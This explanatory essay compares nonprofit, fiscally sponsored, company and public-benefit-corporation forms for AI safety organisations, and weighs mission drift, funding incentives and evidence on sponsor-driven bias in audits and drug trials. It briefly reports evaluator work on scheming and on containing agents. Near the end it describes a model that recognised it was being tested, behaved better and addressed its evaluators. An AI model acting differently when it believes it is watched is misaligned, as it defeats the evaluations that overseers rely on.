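# Nonprofit or For-Profit: Legal Form and Mission Drift in AI Safety Research Organisations

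## What legal forms do AI safety organisations take, and what does each allow?

AI safety research organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, some examine the inner workings of neural networks, and others train researchers or advise governments. The legal form their founders choose determines who controls the organisation, who may take money out of it and who can go to court if it abandons its purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the charity that housed it to become a company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

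Nearly all small AI safety groups take one of four legal forms: a nonprofit, a project under a fiscal sponsor, an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation. The rules below are those of the United States and, for companies, of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

### The nonprofit

In this field "nonprofit" usually means a 501(c)(3), after the section of US tax law that exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations from income tax. It has a board but no owners. It may earn a surplus, but it may not pay it out to the people who control it, beyond reasonable pay for their work. Economists call this the nondistribution constraint. This constraint also rules out selling shares, because a share is a claim on profit. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose, so they can turn down money without a shareholder suing them.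 When a nonprofit closes, its property has to stay in exempt use. Under the tax regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), an organisation does not qualify for exemption if its articles would give its remaining assets to members or shareholders.

A nonprofit does not have to live on donations. The regulation allows a 501(c)(3) to run a business, even as a substantial part of its activities, provided the business furthers the exempt purpose; profit from unrelated trade is taxable. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and an arm of the investment firm Bridgewater. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so as not to subsidise its clients, and puts any profit back into its research. Most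 of its money still comes from grants and gifts. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, an advice essay for founders of AI safety projects, correctly notes that a nonprofit can have customers but not investors.

The exemption also limits political activity. The IRS summary *Exemption requirements* bars organisations from taking any part in election campaigns and from lobbying as a substantial part of their work. They may still research AI policy and argue for a view, as long as they do not exist mainly to get laws passed or defeated.

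Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, fit the tax categories less neatly than a university laboratory does. "Testing for public safety" is an exempt purpose in its own right and seems to describe their work, but organisations exempt on that ground are the only 501(c)(3)s whose donors get no tax deduction. An evaluator that wants deductible gifts therefore has to qualify as scientific, educational or charitable. But the regulation excludes from scientific research the "ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products" that accompanies commercial operations. Research counts as being in the public interest if, for example, the organisation publishes the results or does the work for a government, even if a sponsor keeps the patents. An evaluator with a contract from an AI developer can therefore still qualify, though a laboratory that worked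 only for the company that created it would not. The rule dates from the 1960s and was not written with confidential pre-release tests of chatbots in mind. Whether such tests are science or ordinary product testing probably depends on how much the evaluator publishes.

A charity can also lose its tax exemption by serving a private interest too much, even if nobody steals from it. In one example in the regulation, a charity exists to teach a training programme devised by its president, whose company owns the rights, sets the tuition fees and collects royalties. The charity loses its exemption even if the royalties are reasonable. Founders who want to run a nonprofit alongside a company have to avoid this arrangement.

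State attorneys general oversee nonprofits (jeanne-s, 2026). The IRS can tax insiders who take excessive benefits and the managers who approved them, and it can also withdraw a nonprofit's tax exemption. Donors and members of the public who want the rules enforced usually have to persuade one of these authorities to act.

### The project under a fiscal sponsor

A small group with a grant offer may not want to wait for its own tax exemption. It can instead become a project of a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the project's donations and is legally responsible for it. Donors can deduct their gifts because the sponsor is the legal recipient.

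Fiscal sponsorship takes several forms, and Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) covers the two most common. In Model A, the comprehensive kind, the project is a programme of the sponsor and has no separate legal entity, as a summary chart called *The Models* shows. Its paid staff are generally the sponsor's employees. The sponsor's board has the final say over the project, and the sponsor owns all its assets, including whatever the project has built. If the sponsor gets into financial trouble, the project's money is at risk. The sponsor usually charges 10 to 15% of donations. In Model C, the project is a separate body that manages its own affairs. The sponsor passes donations on to it as grants, typically for a fee of 4 to 9%, and remains answerable for their charitable use.

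Founders of a Model A project do not control it, which they can easily overlook. Even if they raised all the money and hired all the staff, the sponsor's board can change the project's direction if it dislikes it. In practice, many sponsors leave projects alone, and projects often start under a sponsor before becoming independent. For example, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was a project of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative before 2024 and is now an independent charity, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

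### The ordinary company and the public benefit corporation

An ordinary company is owned by its shareholders, who elect the board, receive the dividends and divide what remains after the creditors when the company closes. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only where doing so also benefits the shareholders financially. This leaves directors considerable discretion in day-to-day decisions, since they can usually argue that careful safety work protects the firm's reputation. They have less discretion when they sell control of the company, because the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders.

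The public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes that duty. Delaware created the form in 2013. The statute, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, defines it as "a for-profit corporation", although its name leads people to think of a charity. A PBC can sell shares and pay dividends, and donors get no charitable deduction for gifts to it. The form is no longer a novelty, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or soon plan to.

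What sets a PBC apart is that its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance three things:

- the financial interests of the shareholders
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit in the charter

Directors of an ordinary company may consider the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects only as means to shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance all three. The statute gives no weights or order of priority. A director meets the duty by studying the matter properly, having no conflict of interest and avoiding a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help, and only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over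 the balance. The company must report on its public benefit to shareholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. MPower was running out of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue deal that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. The shares had been valued at $15.50 in 2021. The deal would raise the lenders' holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved it, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

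The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) cannot have a duty simply to get the best price, because the statute requires them to balance price against other considerations. The shareholders challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the students or the public benefit.

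On this reasoning, the board of a safety organisation formed as a PBC could refuse a higher bid from a buyer it thought reckless. The same deference also protects a board that considers the mission, gives it very little weight and sells. The ruling did not find that MPower had served its purpose well. Cooley notes that the company won because the plaintiffs never pleaded that the directors had failed to balance competing interests, not because the record proved that they had done so.

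Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. The AI developer xAI, which had registered as a benefit corporation under a similar law in Nevada, ended that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks the governance of AI companies, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for a year afterwards.

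A PBC also differs from a certified B Corp, which is a company certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies against social and environmental standards. Several kinds of for-profit entity can hold the certificate, and becoming a benefit corporation is one way to meet its legal requirements, according to B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?*. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* notes that benefit corporations have no set performance standard, and that a nonprofit can be neither a benefit corporation nor a certified B Corp.

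| | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Sponsored project (Model A) | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Its own board | The sponsor's board | A board that shareholders elect | A board that shareholders elect |
| Whom directors owe duties | The organisation and its exempt purpose | The sponsor and its exempt purpose | The company and its shareholders | The company and its shareholders, with a duty to balance other interests |
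| Can it sell shares? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can donors deduct gifts? | Yes, except for public-safety testing bodies | Yes, as gifts to the sponsor | No | No |
| Surplus | Stays in the organisation | Belongs to the sponsor, for charitable use | May go to shareholders | May go to shareholders |
| Assets on closure | Another exempt purpose, or government | Remain with the sponsor | Shareholders, after creditors | Shareholders, after creditors |
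| Who can enforce the purpose | State attorneys general; the IRS | The sponsor's board, and the officials who oversee the sponsor | Usually no public purpose to enforce | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

### Who has chosen what

As of late 2026, the nonprofits include Epoch AI, MATS and METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which dates from 2000, also started as nonprofits.

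Apollo Research is now a PBC. Luthien, a much smaller group building products for the coding-agent market, announced a similar conversion in 2026, while the IRS was still deciding its charitable status. It converted partly because the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profits. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, also began as a nonprofit and spun off a company. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting neural networks, and Gray Swan, which sells security testing, are companies too. Delaware lets a PBC leave the label out of its name, so confirming whether a company is a PBC may require checking its charter.

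Apollo, Luthien and Elicit all changed from nonprofits to companies, and none of the groups listed here has made the opposite change. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule.

The frontier developers, which train the most capable models, all operate through for-profit companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI is a PBC under a nonprofit foundation, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to ordinary companies. Government institutes have neither shareholders nor a charitable board. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, is part of the British government. It tests models and helps fund outside evaluators such as METR.

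### Mission drift and independence

Mission drift is a lasting gap between an organisation's founding purpose and what it does. A reasoned change of method is not drift. METR, for example, became known for measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its stated mission is to find and publish evidence about the abilities of AI systems, the risks they pose and how well safeguards work. The newer research clearly fits that mission, and METR would arguably serve it worse by keeping to its old tests while the danger moved elsewhere. Organisations can revise their mission statements to match whatever they now do, so it is fairer to judge them against what they told their supporters at the start.

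A research organisation is independent if it can choose questions, reach findings and publish them without a payer, an owner or a supplier of access changing the result. Nonprofit status does not guarantee this, because the nondistribution constraint restricts what an organisation does with its surplus but not what it may agree to in a contract with a client. For example, OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems for FrontierMath, the best-known benchmark from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which tests AI models' mathematical ability. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 whose answers Epoch would hold back. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024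 but received permission only ahead of the launch of o3, an OpenAI model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

Epoch remained free to test any model on the problems and publish the scores, so there is no sign that OpenAI altered a finding. But Epoch had agreed to give up control over when the public learned who had paid for the test and who could see the answers. Readers needed both facts to judge OpenAI's results on the test.

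## What are the arguments for each form?

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, sets out the usual economic argument for nonprofits. Some buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. A parent who pays a nursery in advance cannot watch the staff all day, and a donor to famine relief never sees the food arrive. A seller in such a market can cut corners without losing the sale, and an owner who may keep the savings has a reason to do so. Hansmann calls this contract failure. The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying out its profits to the people who control it, so its managers gain less from cheating, even if they are no more honest than other managers. Buyers who understand this will prefer to deal with nonprofits.

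In reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is a much weaker force among nonprofits that sell services, such as nursing homes, than among those that depend on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a law review article written in reply to Hansmann, goes further and applies the idea only to donors. An AI safety group funded by grants therefore fits the theory well, while an evaluator funded by fees from AI developers may hardly fit it at all.

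### A founder's choice in numbers

Why would a founder who cares only about personal gain ever give up the right to the profits? Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, answered with a small model. A founder picks a legal form, sells one item, collects the price, and only then decides how good to make it. The buyer cannot sue over poor quality because no court could verify it. The founder tries to maximise

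U = I + V(Z) − b(Q − q)

Here, I is the founder's cash income and Z is spending on perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, which the founder values at V(Z). Q is top quality and q is the quality the founder delivers. The founder loses b for each point by which q falls short of Q, where b can represent a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The founder of a company takes the whole surplus as income, while the founder of a nonprofit can only spend it on perks. The basic model assumes that a dollar of perks is worth d dollars to the founder, where d is less than 1.

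A company's owner keeps every dollar saved, and so lowers quality to the level where one more point would cost exactly b to produce. The nonprofit's founder gets only d out of each dollar saved and stops cutting sooner, where one more point would cost b/d. Buyers foresee this. They pay z for top quality and deduct m for each point they expect to be missing, so the nonprofit can charge more. Write N for the quality the nonprofit delivers, F for the company's, and c for the cost of producing each. The founder chooses the nonprofit if

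(b + m)(N − F) − [c(N) − c(F)] > (1 − d)[z − m(Q − N) − c(N)]

The left side is the benefit of being able to promise better work, minus the cost of that work. The right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus as perks.

Suppose the item is a safety test of a new AI model. In this invented example, top quality is 5 points, a test of quality q costs 5q² thousand dollars to run, and buyers pay $300,000 for a top-quality test. The founder minds each missing point as much as losing $40,000 and values a dollar of perks at 80 cents. The company then delivers 4 points and the nonprofit delivers 5.

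| Thousands of dollars | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 80 | 125 |
| Price if buyers deduct 20 per missing point | 280 | 300 |
| Value to the founder | 160 | 140 |
| Price if buyers deduct 100 per missing point | 200 | 300 |
| Value to the founder | 80 | 140 |

The founder does better with a company if buyers deduct less than $40,000 for the missing point, and with a nonprofit if they deduct more. (The article's formal proposition reverses the direction, but its proof and discussion agree with the figures here.) If the price of a top-quality test doubles to $600,000, the threshold rises to $100,000, because the founder has more to lose by taking the surplus as perks. So the model predicts that founders will choose companies where there is a lot of money to be made, even if quality is hard to check.

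The promise is credible only if the founder cannot collect the money and then turn the nonprofit into a company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made the promise fairly credible, because a converted charity's profits remain restricted. But Apollo, Luthien and Elicit have all moved from nonprofit to company in some form, which gives supporters of a young AI safety charity more reason for doubt than Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests.

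An unrestricted gift to a company adds to the owner's profit but doesn't change the decision about quality. In a nonprofit, the gift pays for perks, and if each further perk is worth less than the last, cutting corners to afford another becomes less tempting. A donor who wants better work would therefore favour a nonprofit even without a tax deduction. The model also predicts that donors withdraw a dollar for every dollar the nonprofit earns elsewhere. Real donors are probably less exact, but an evaluator that starts selling to developers should expect some of its donors to ask whether it still needs their money.

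*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects this whole argument. Managers like leisure as well as money, and poor work takes less effort, so the nondistribution constraint doesn't stop them from working less. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, b becomes negative, and both forms then deliver the worst quality they can. This seems too pessimistic for safety research, where many founders start with a strong interest in the result. But those founders would care about the result under either form. Glaeser and Shleifer concede this when they write that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a company without anyone doubting her commitment to the poor.

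Another argument against nonprofits is that weak governance lets their most senior workers take over and run them much like cooperatives, as Glaeser (2002) argued in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*. He saw signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and the church, though all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. A safety laboratory with this problem would study whatever its best researchers found interesting.

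Hwang and Lund (2025), however, describe large businesses under nonprofit control, including the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the *Guardian* newspaper. In a summary of the work, they report long economic success where the standard theory would predict waste. These firms had products that sold well, so the finding is better evidence about nonprofit-controlled companies than about a ten-person research group funded by grants.

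### Who is the buyer of safety research?

Of those who pay for safety research, donors most need protection. A foundation can read a group's papers, but it cannot observe whether the work made a catastrophe less likely, and it usually cannot get its money back. Professional grantmakers judge research better than the public does, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

AI developers are much better able to guard against poor work. They employ people who can tell a good test from a poor one, and they buy repeatedly, so a careless evaluator risks losing a client. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that reputation and competition can substitute for the nonprofit form. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) cite a later result by Vlassopoulos that the for-profit form can be the better choice once the model includes reputation.

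A pre-release safety test is supposed to protect people who are not party to the sale. The public and regulators rely on the result, but the developer pays for the test. The developer may want a rigorous test, since a dangerous product can ruin the company, or it may want a quick and lenient one. If it wants a lenient test, it won't pay less for lower quality, so an evaluator's founder has no commercial reason to choose a nonprofit. Hansmann's theory of contract failure is about sellers who cheat buyers, but here buyer and seller can both be content with a bad test. The nondistribution constraint is only a partial remedy, because a nonprofit evaluator still needs fees to pay its staff.

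Businesses that buy tools for monitoring AI agents fall in between. They can see whether a tool catches the failures that happen every week, but not how it would perform against a rare and deliberate attempt by a highly capable system to get round it.

Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of diamonds in a footnote. Diamond sellers are ordinary companies, even though few customers can judge a stone. The Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the stones, is a nonprofit, presumably so that buyers will not suspect sellers of corrupting it. If AI safety followed this pattern, companies would sell the tools and nonprofits would make the assessments that outsiders need to trust.

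### The case for companies

In its July 2026 advice to founders, Manifund, a nonprofit platform for charitable funding, rejects the idea that nonprofits exist to do good and companies to make money, because companies also create value for their customers. However, a company gets paid only for benefits it can withhold from people who do not pay. Because any organisation tends to drift towards its incentives, Manifund advises founders to ask which source of money best tracks the good they want to do.

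The most important argument for the for-profit form is that it lets an organisation grow larger. A company can sell shares, spend the money on growth, earn revenue and then raise more. *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) puts venture capital in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. It cites one start-up, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it extremely difficult to run a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year, or roughly 150 people. Universities routinely run on more than that, so the limit must apply to young organisations that depend on donations. It matters most for experimental work, which needs a lot of computing power. *GiveWell for AI safety*, a review of giving opportunities,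 suggests that the cost of computing is why so much of the nonprofit work it found is theoretical.

Depending on a few funders is risky and limits growth. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a forum post from April 2026. Manifund adds that money for the field may grow a hundredfold, but the number of trusted grantmakers cannot. A company that finds customers can grow without asking grantmakers for money.

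Companies also find it easier to hire, because they can pay staff partly in shares. They learn faster too, since a company can find out within days whether people want its product, while a nonprofit waits 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, by Manifund's estimate, and then learns whether a grantmaker believes its story.

Only some of this is an argument for choosing a company as the legal form, since a nonprofit can have paying customers too. Manifund itself covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform, and says it likes the fee because the income would disappear if users stopped finding the service helpful. A founder who wants the discipline of having customers, but doesn't need to raise much capital or pay staff in shares, can get it in a nonprofit.

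### What customers can tell a company

The argument about feedback had already come up on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Dave Orr argued there that nonprofits easily end up doing work that pleases funders and changes nothing, while a business finds out at once whether it is making progress. Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, disagreed, and the April 2026 post quotes both. Woods accepts that having to please funders distorts a group's incentives slightly, but argues that most funders want to improve the world. Customers want to solve their own immediate problems. Their purchases show whether a product helps them, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. A company may get steadily better at making something that sells while its founders believe they are making AI safer.

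The reply in that exchange was that an excellent test for dangerous AI behaviour achieves nothing if no developer uses it. This is a good point about adoption, and sales of a test or monitoring tool are evidence that someone uses it. But sales are not evidence that the tool measures the right thing, and the people best placed to check that are often not the customers.

Safety work sold to this year's customers also builds protection for later if tools made for today's AI agents carry over to far more capable ones. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that many will, for instance because computer security depends little on how a model works inside. The post calls this assumption "very load-bearing" and says that readers who reject it should not be convinced by its case for products. If the tools don't carry over, a company would be earning revenue from work that will soon be useless.

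Mawby and Landes argue that mission drift is often good when the original mission was poor. Grant-funded researchers can spend years on the wrong problem, while a lack of sales forces a company to notice its mistake. They are right that a failed company is easier to spot than a useless research programme. But the market moves a company towards problems somebody will pay to solve, and the most serious risks may have no paying customer. Mawby and Landes expect many start-ups to drift from safety into work on AI capabilities or into neighbouring markets that grow faster. Founders may not notice the drift, because, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned, each step is easy to rationalise at the time.

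Manifund's own list of exceptions is long. It thinks nonprofits are the clearer fit for:

- research meant for publication, which anyone can use without paying
- work for those who cannot pay
- public advocacy
- projects that have no room to grow
- work that revenue would corrupt, with watchdogs over AI laboratories as the example

These exceptions cover much of what AI safety organisations do. Manifund also names Apollo Research as a good example of a group that sells safety services, and Apollo tests the AI models of the same companies that a watchdog would monitor. An evaluator's founders therefore have to decide whether it will be a supplier to developers or a check on them before they choose a legal form, and many will want it to be both.

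Ben Stewart, who works at the grantmaker Longview but was writing in a personal capacity, replied under Manifund's post the next day. He argued that a few organisations achieve most of the profit, and a few achieve most of the social impact. Reaching the top in either takes obsession, he wrote, and the choices that lead to exceptional profits usually differ from those that lead to exceptional impact. In his view, a company with high profit and middling impact is of no interest to a philanthropist, while one with high impact and middling profit might as well have been a nonprofit.

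Austin, one of Manifund's two authors, agreed that the biggest companies are not obviously the ones that do the most good. He defended companies because a successful founder has money to put into the next project, whereas a founder who succeeds at a nonprofit has to hope that grantmakers notice. He would like large foundations to act as final buyers, paying prizes for good work after the fact, while investors fund the young companies that compete for them. This would deal with Woods's objection, because the customer would want less risk. It would also put grantmakers back in charge of judging impact, which Manifund said they could not do at a hundred times the present scale.

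Stewart doubted that grantmakers are such a bottleneck. He roughly estimated that venture capital firms invest $4 million to $8 million per employee each year, and that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gives away about $5.9 million. If that is right, venture capital is bigger mainly because it employs far more people, and philanthropy could also grow by hiring. Carol, the Manifund essay's main author, replied that grantmakers may be holding back for fear of funding harmful or low-quality projects, in which case more money would not speed them up. Neither had data to settle the question.

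### A tax break against a chance of growth

Manifund compares the tax advantage of a charity with the growth potential of a company. Gifts to a charity are deductible and investments in a company are not, so a donor who pays tax at 37% can give a charity $100 of pre-tax income or put the $63 left after tax into a company. The donated budget is therefore 59% larger (100/63 ≈ 1.59). But if being a company adds a 10% chance of growing to ten times the size, the organisation's expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, a gain of 90%.

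Manifund concludes that growth can matter far more than the deduction, but on its own figures the company's lead is only about 20% (1.90 against 1.59). Suppose the company drifts, doing what sells instead of what reduces risk, and loses some of its value per dollar. The two forms tie if it loses about 16% (1 − 1.59/1.90), and the nonprofit does better if it loses more.

A drift of 16% is small, equivalent to one researcher in six working on features that customers want but that do nothing for safety. But the break-even point changes a lot when the assumptions change.

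| Assumption | Nonprofit | Company before drift | Drift at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 1.59 | 1.90 | 16% |
| The deduction is worth 24%, not 37% | 1.32 | 1.90 | 31% |
| The chance of growing tenfold is 20% | 1.59 | 2.80 | 43% |
| The chance of growing tenfold is 5% | 1.59 | 1.45 | Nonprofit ahead without any drift |
| Impact rises with the square root of size | 1.26 | 1.22 | Nonprofit ahead without any drift |

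The last row matters most because Manifund assumes in its comparison that an organisation ten times as large does ten times as much good. That may be roughly true of a monitoring tool used by ten times as many businesses. It is much less likely to be true of research, where the first good paper on a problem is usually worth more than the tenth. If impact grows only with the square root of size, a company ten times as large does about 3.2 times as much good, and the chance of growth no longer makes up for the lost deduction.

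Other adjustments favour the company. The calculation spreads drift evenly, but a company that stays small may never face much pressure from investors. If only the company that grows tenfold drifts, it can lose about 31% of its value before the nonprofit catches up. Investors might otherwise have put their money into an ordinary start-up rather than given it to charity, in which case the cause loses nothing from the missing deduction. The same is roughly true of money already in a charitable foundation, since the donor took the deduction when giving it. Leaving aside any tax the company owes, a foundation would compare 1.00 for the nonprofit with 1.90 for the company, so the company could lose 47% of its value to drift and still match the nonprofit.

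## Does it matter who pays for safety research?

What a researcher studies or publishes can depend on who pays for the research, who grants access to unreleased models, which shares the staff own and where they hope to work next. Legal form does not determine any of these, and a charity and a company can depend on the same client.

Paying clients have leverage over any seller that wants repeat business. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, both do paid work for AI developers, and either could lose a dissatisfied client.

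An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access to a model before release, and the developer can limit testing time or hide the model's written reasoning. In 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. A nonprofit would have had no better legal claim to more time.

Owning shares in a developer creates a conflict of interest, because a researcher who holds them loses money if a bad finding delays a product. Nonprofit status doesn't prevent this, since both a nonprofit and its staff can own such shares. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it also means that Epoch profits when the companies it studies do well. Legal form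 does matter in one respect, because a developer can buy part or all of a for-profit evaluator but can't buy a stake in a nonprofit.

The hope of future work can also give safety researchers a reason to stay on good terms with an AI laboratory, whoever pays their salary now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI also chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors in November 2026. METR is a nonprofit, so nobody can make that kind of takeover bid for it, but its staff can get job offers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR competes directly with AI laboratories for talent.

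### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that payment terms change findings comes from India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the market the researchers studied, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, and sent the readings to the regulator.

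Rules against cheating already existed. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The plants that disclosed their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

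The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

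Towards the end, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% did when rechecked. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecked readings. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

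The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though too many particulate readings still fell just under the limit for all of them to be accurate. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself across the two systems, the difference in reporting remained. A firm's owners and legal form were the same at both sets of plants, so neither can explain why it reported more honestly at one set than at the other. This makes the comparison a very direct test of whether the terms of payment and checking matter separately from legal form.

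The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could easily undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with rechecks. And random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

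### What sponsors do to drug trials

In medicine the evidence is observational, but it covers far more research. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects was too weak to show a difference either way.

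Careless methods do not seem to explain this. Cochrane found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. However, the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often.

According to Medical Xpress's (2017) coverage of the review, a sponsor can also influence a study through the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting of good results and "spin" in the conclusions. A company can run a technically excellent trial of a question that it already expects to be answered in its favour. Part of the gap may also be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund the drugs most likely to work. The review nonetheless concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checks miss,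 though it rated the evidence on efficacy as only moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

### What carries over to AI

In pre-release tests of AI models, as in Gujarat, the organisation being tested chooses the tester and often pays for the test. Some of the commercial pressure is also the same, because a developer in a hurry to release a model gains little from a test that takes a month.

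Bias in AI evaluations would probably look more like bias in the drug trials than in Gujarat's audits, where auditors invented readings. There is no sign that AI evaluators do that, but a developer can affect the conclusion of an honest report by deciding which model outsiders see, for how long and with what information.

Other features of the Gujarat case have no equivalent in AI. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. By contrast, there is no agreed limit for a model's willingness to deceive, and two competent teams may disagree about how to measure it. A model can also detect that it is being tested, and changing who pays would not fix that. Apollo Research found that Google's Argon model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But Apollo had less confidence in this good result because the model also talked more about being in an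 evaluation, and at one point greeted the evaluators it supposed were reading its reasoning.

Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant closed and its electricity cut off if the plant failed to submit an audit. Most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline them. METR has been careful about the comparison with auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR does not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability.

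AI evaluators should be more reliable than Gujarat's auditors because they publish under their own names and need other researchers to respect their work, whereas the auditors sent their reports to a regulator that gave them little more than a formal review. The 29% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often AI evaluators get things wrong. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, as does the lesson that rules against cheating achieve little while the client still chooses the tester.

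### METR: no fees, but a need for access

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A well-known evaluator can evidently pay its staff without charging the companies it tests, though a new one might struggle to.

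METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers to process. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR says that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove.

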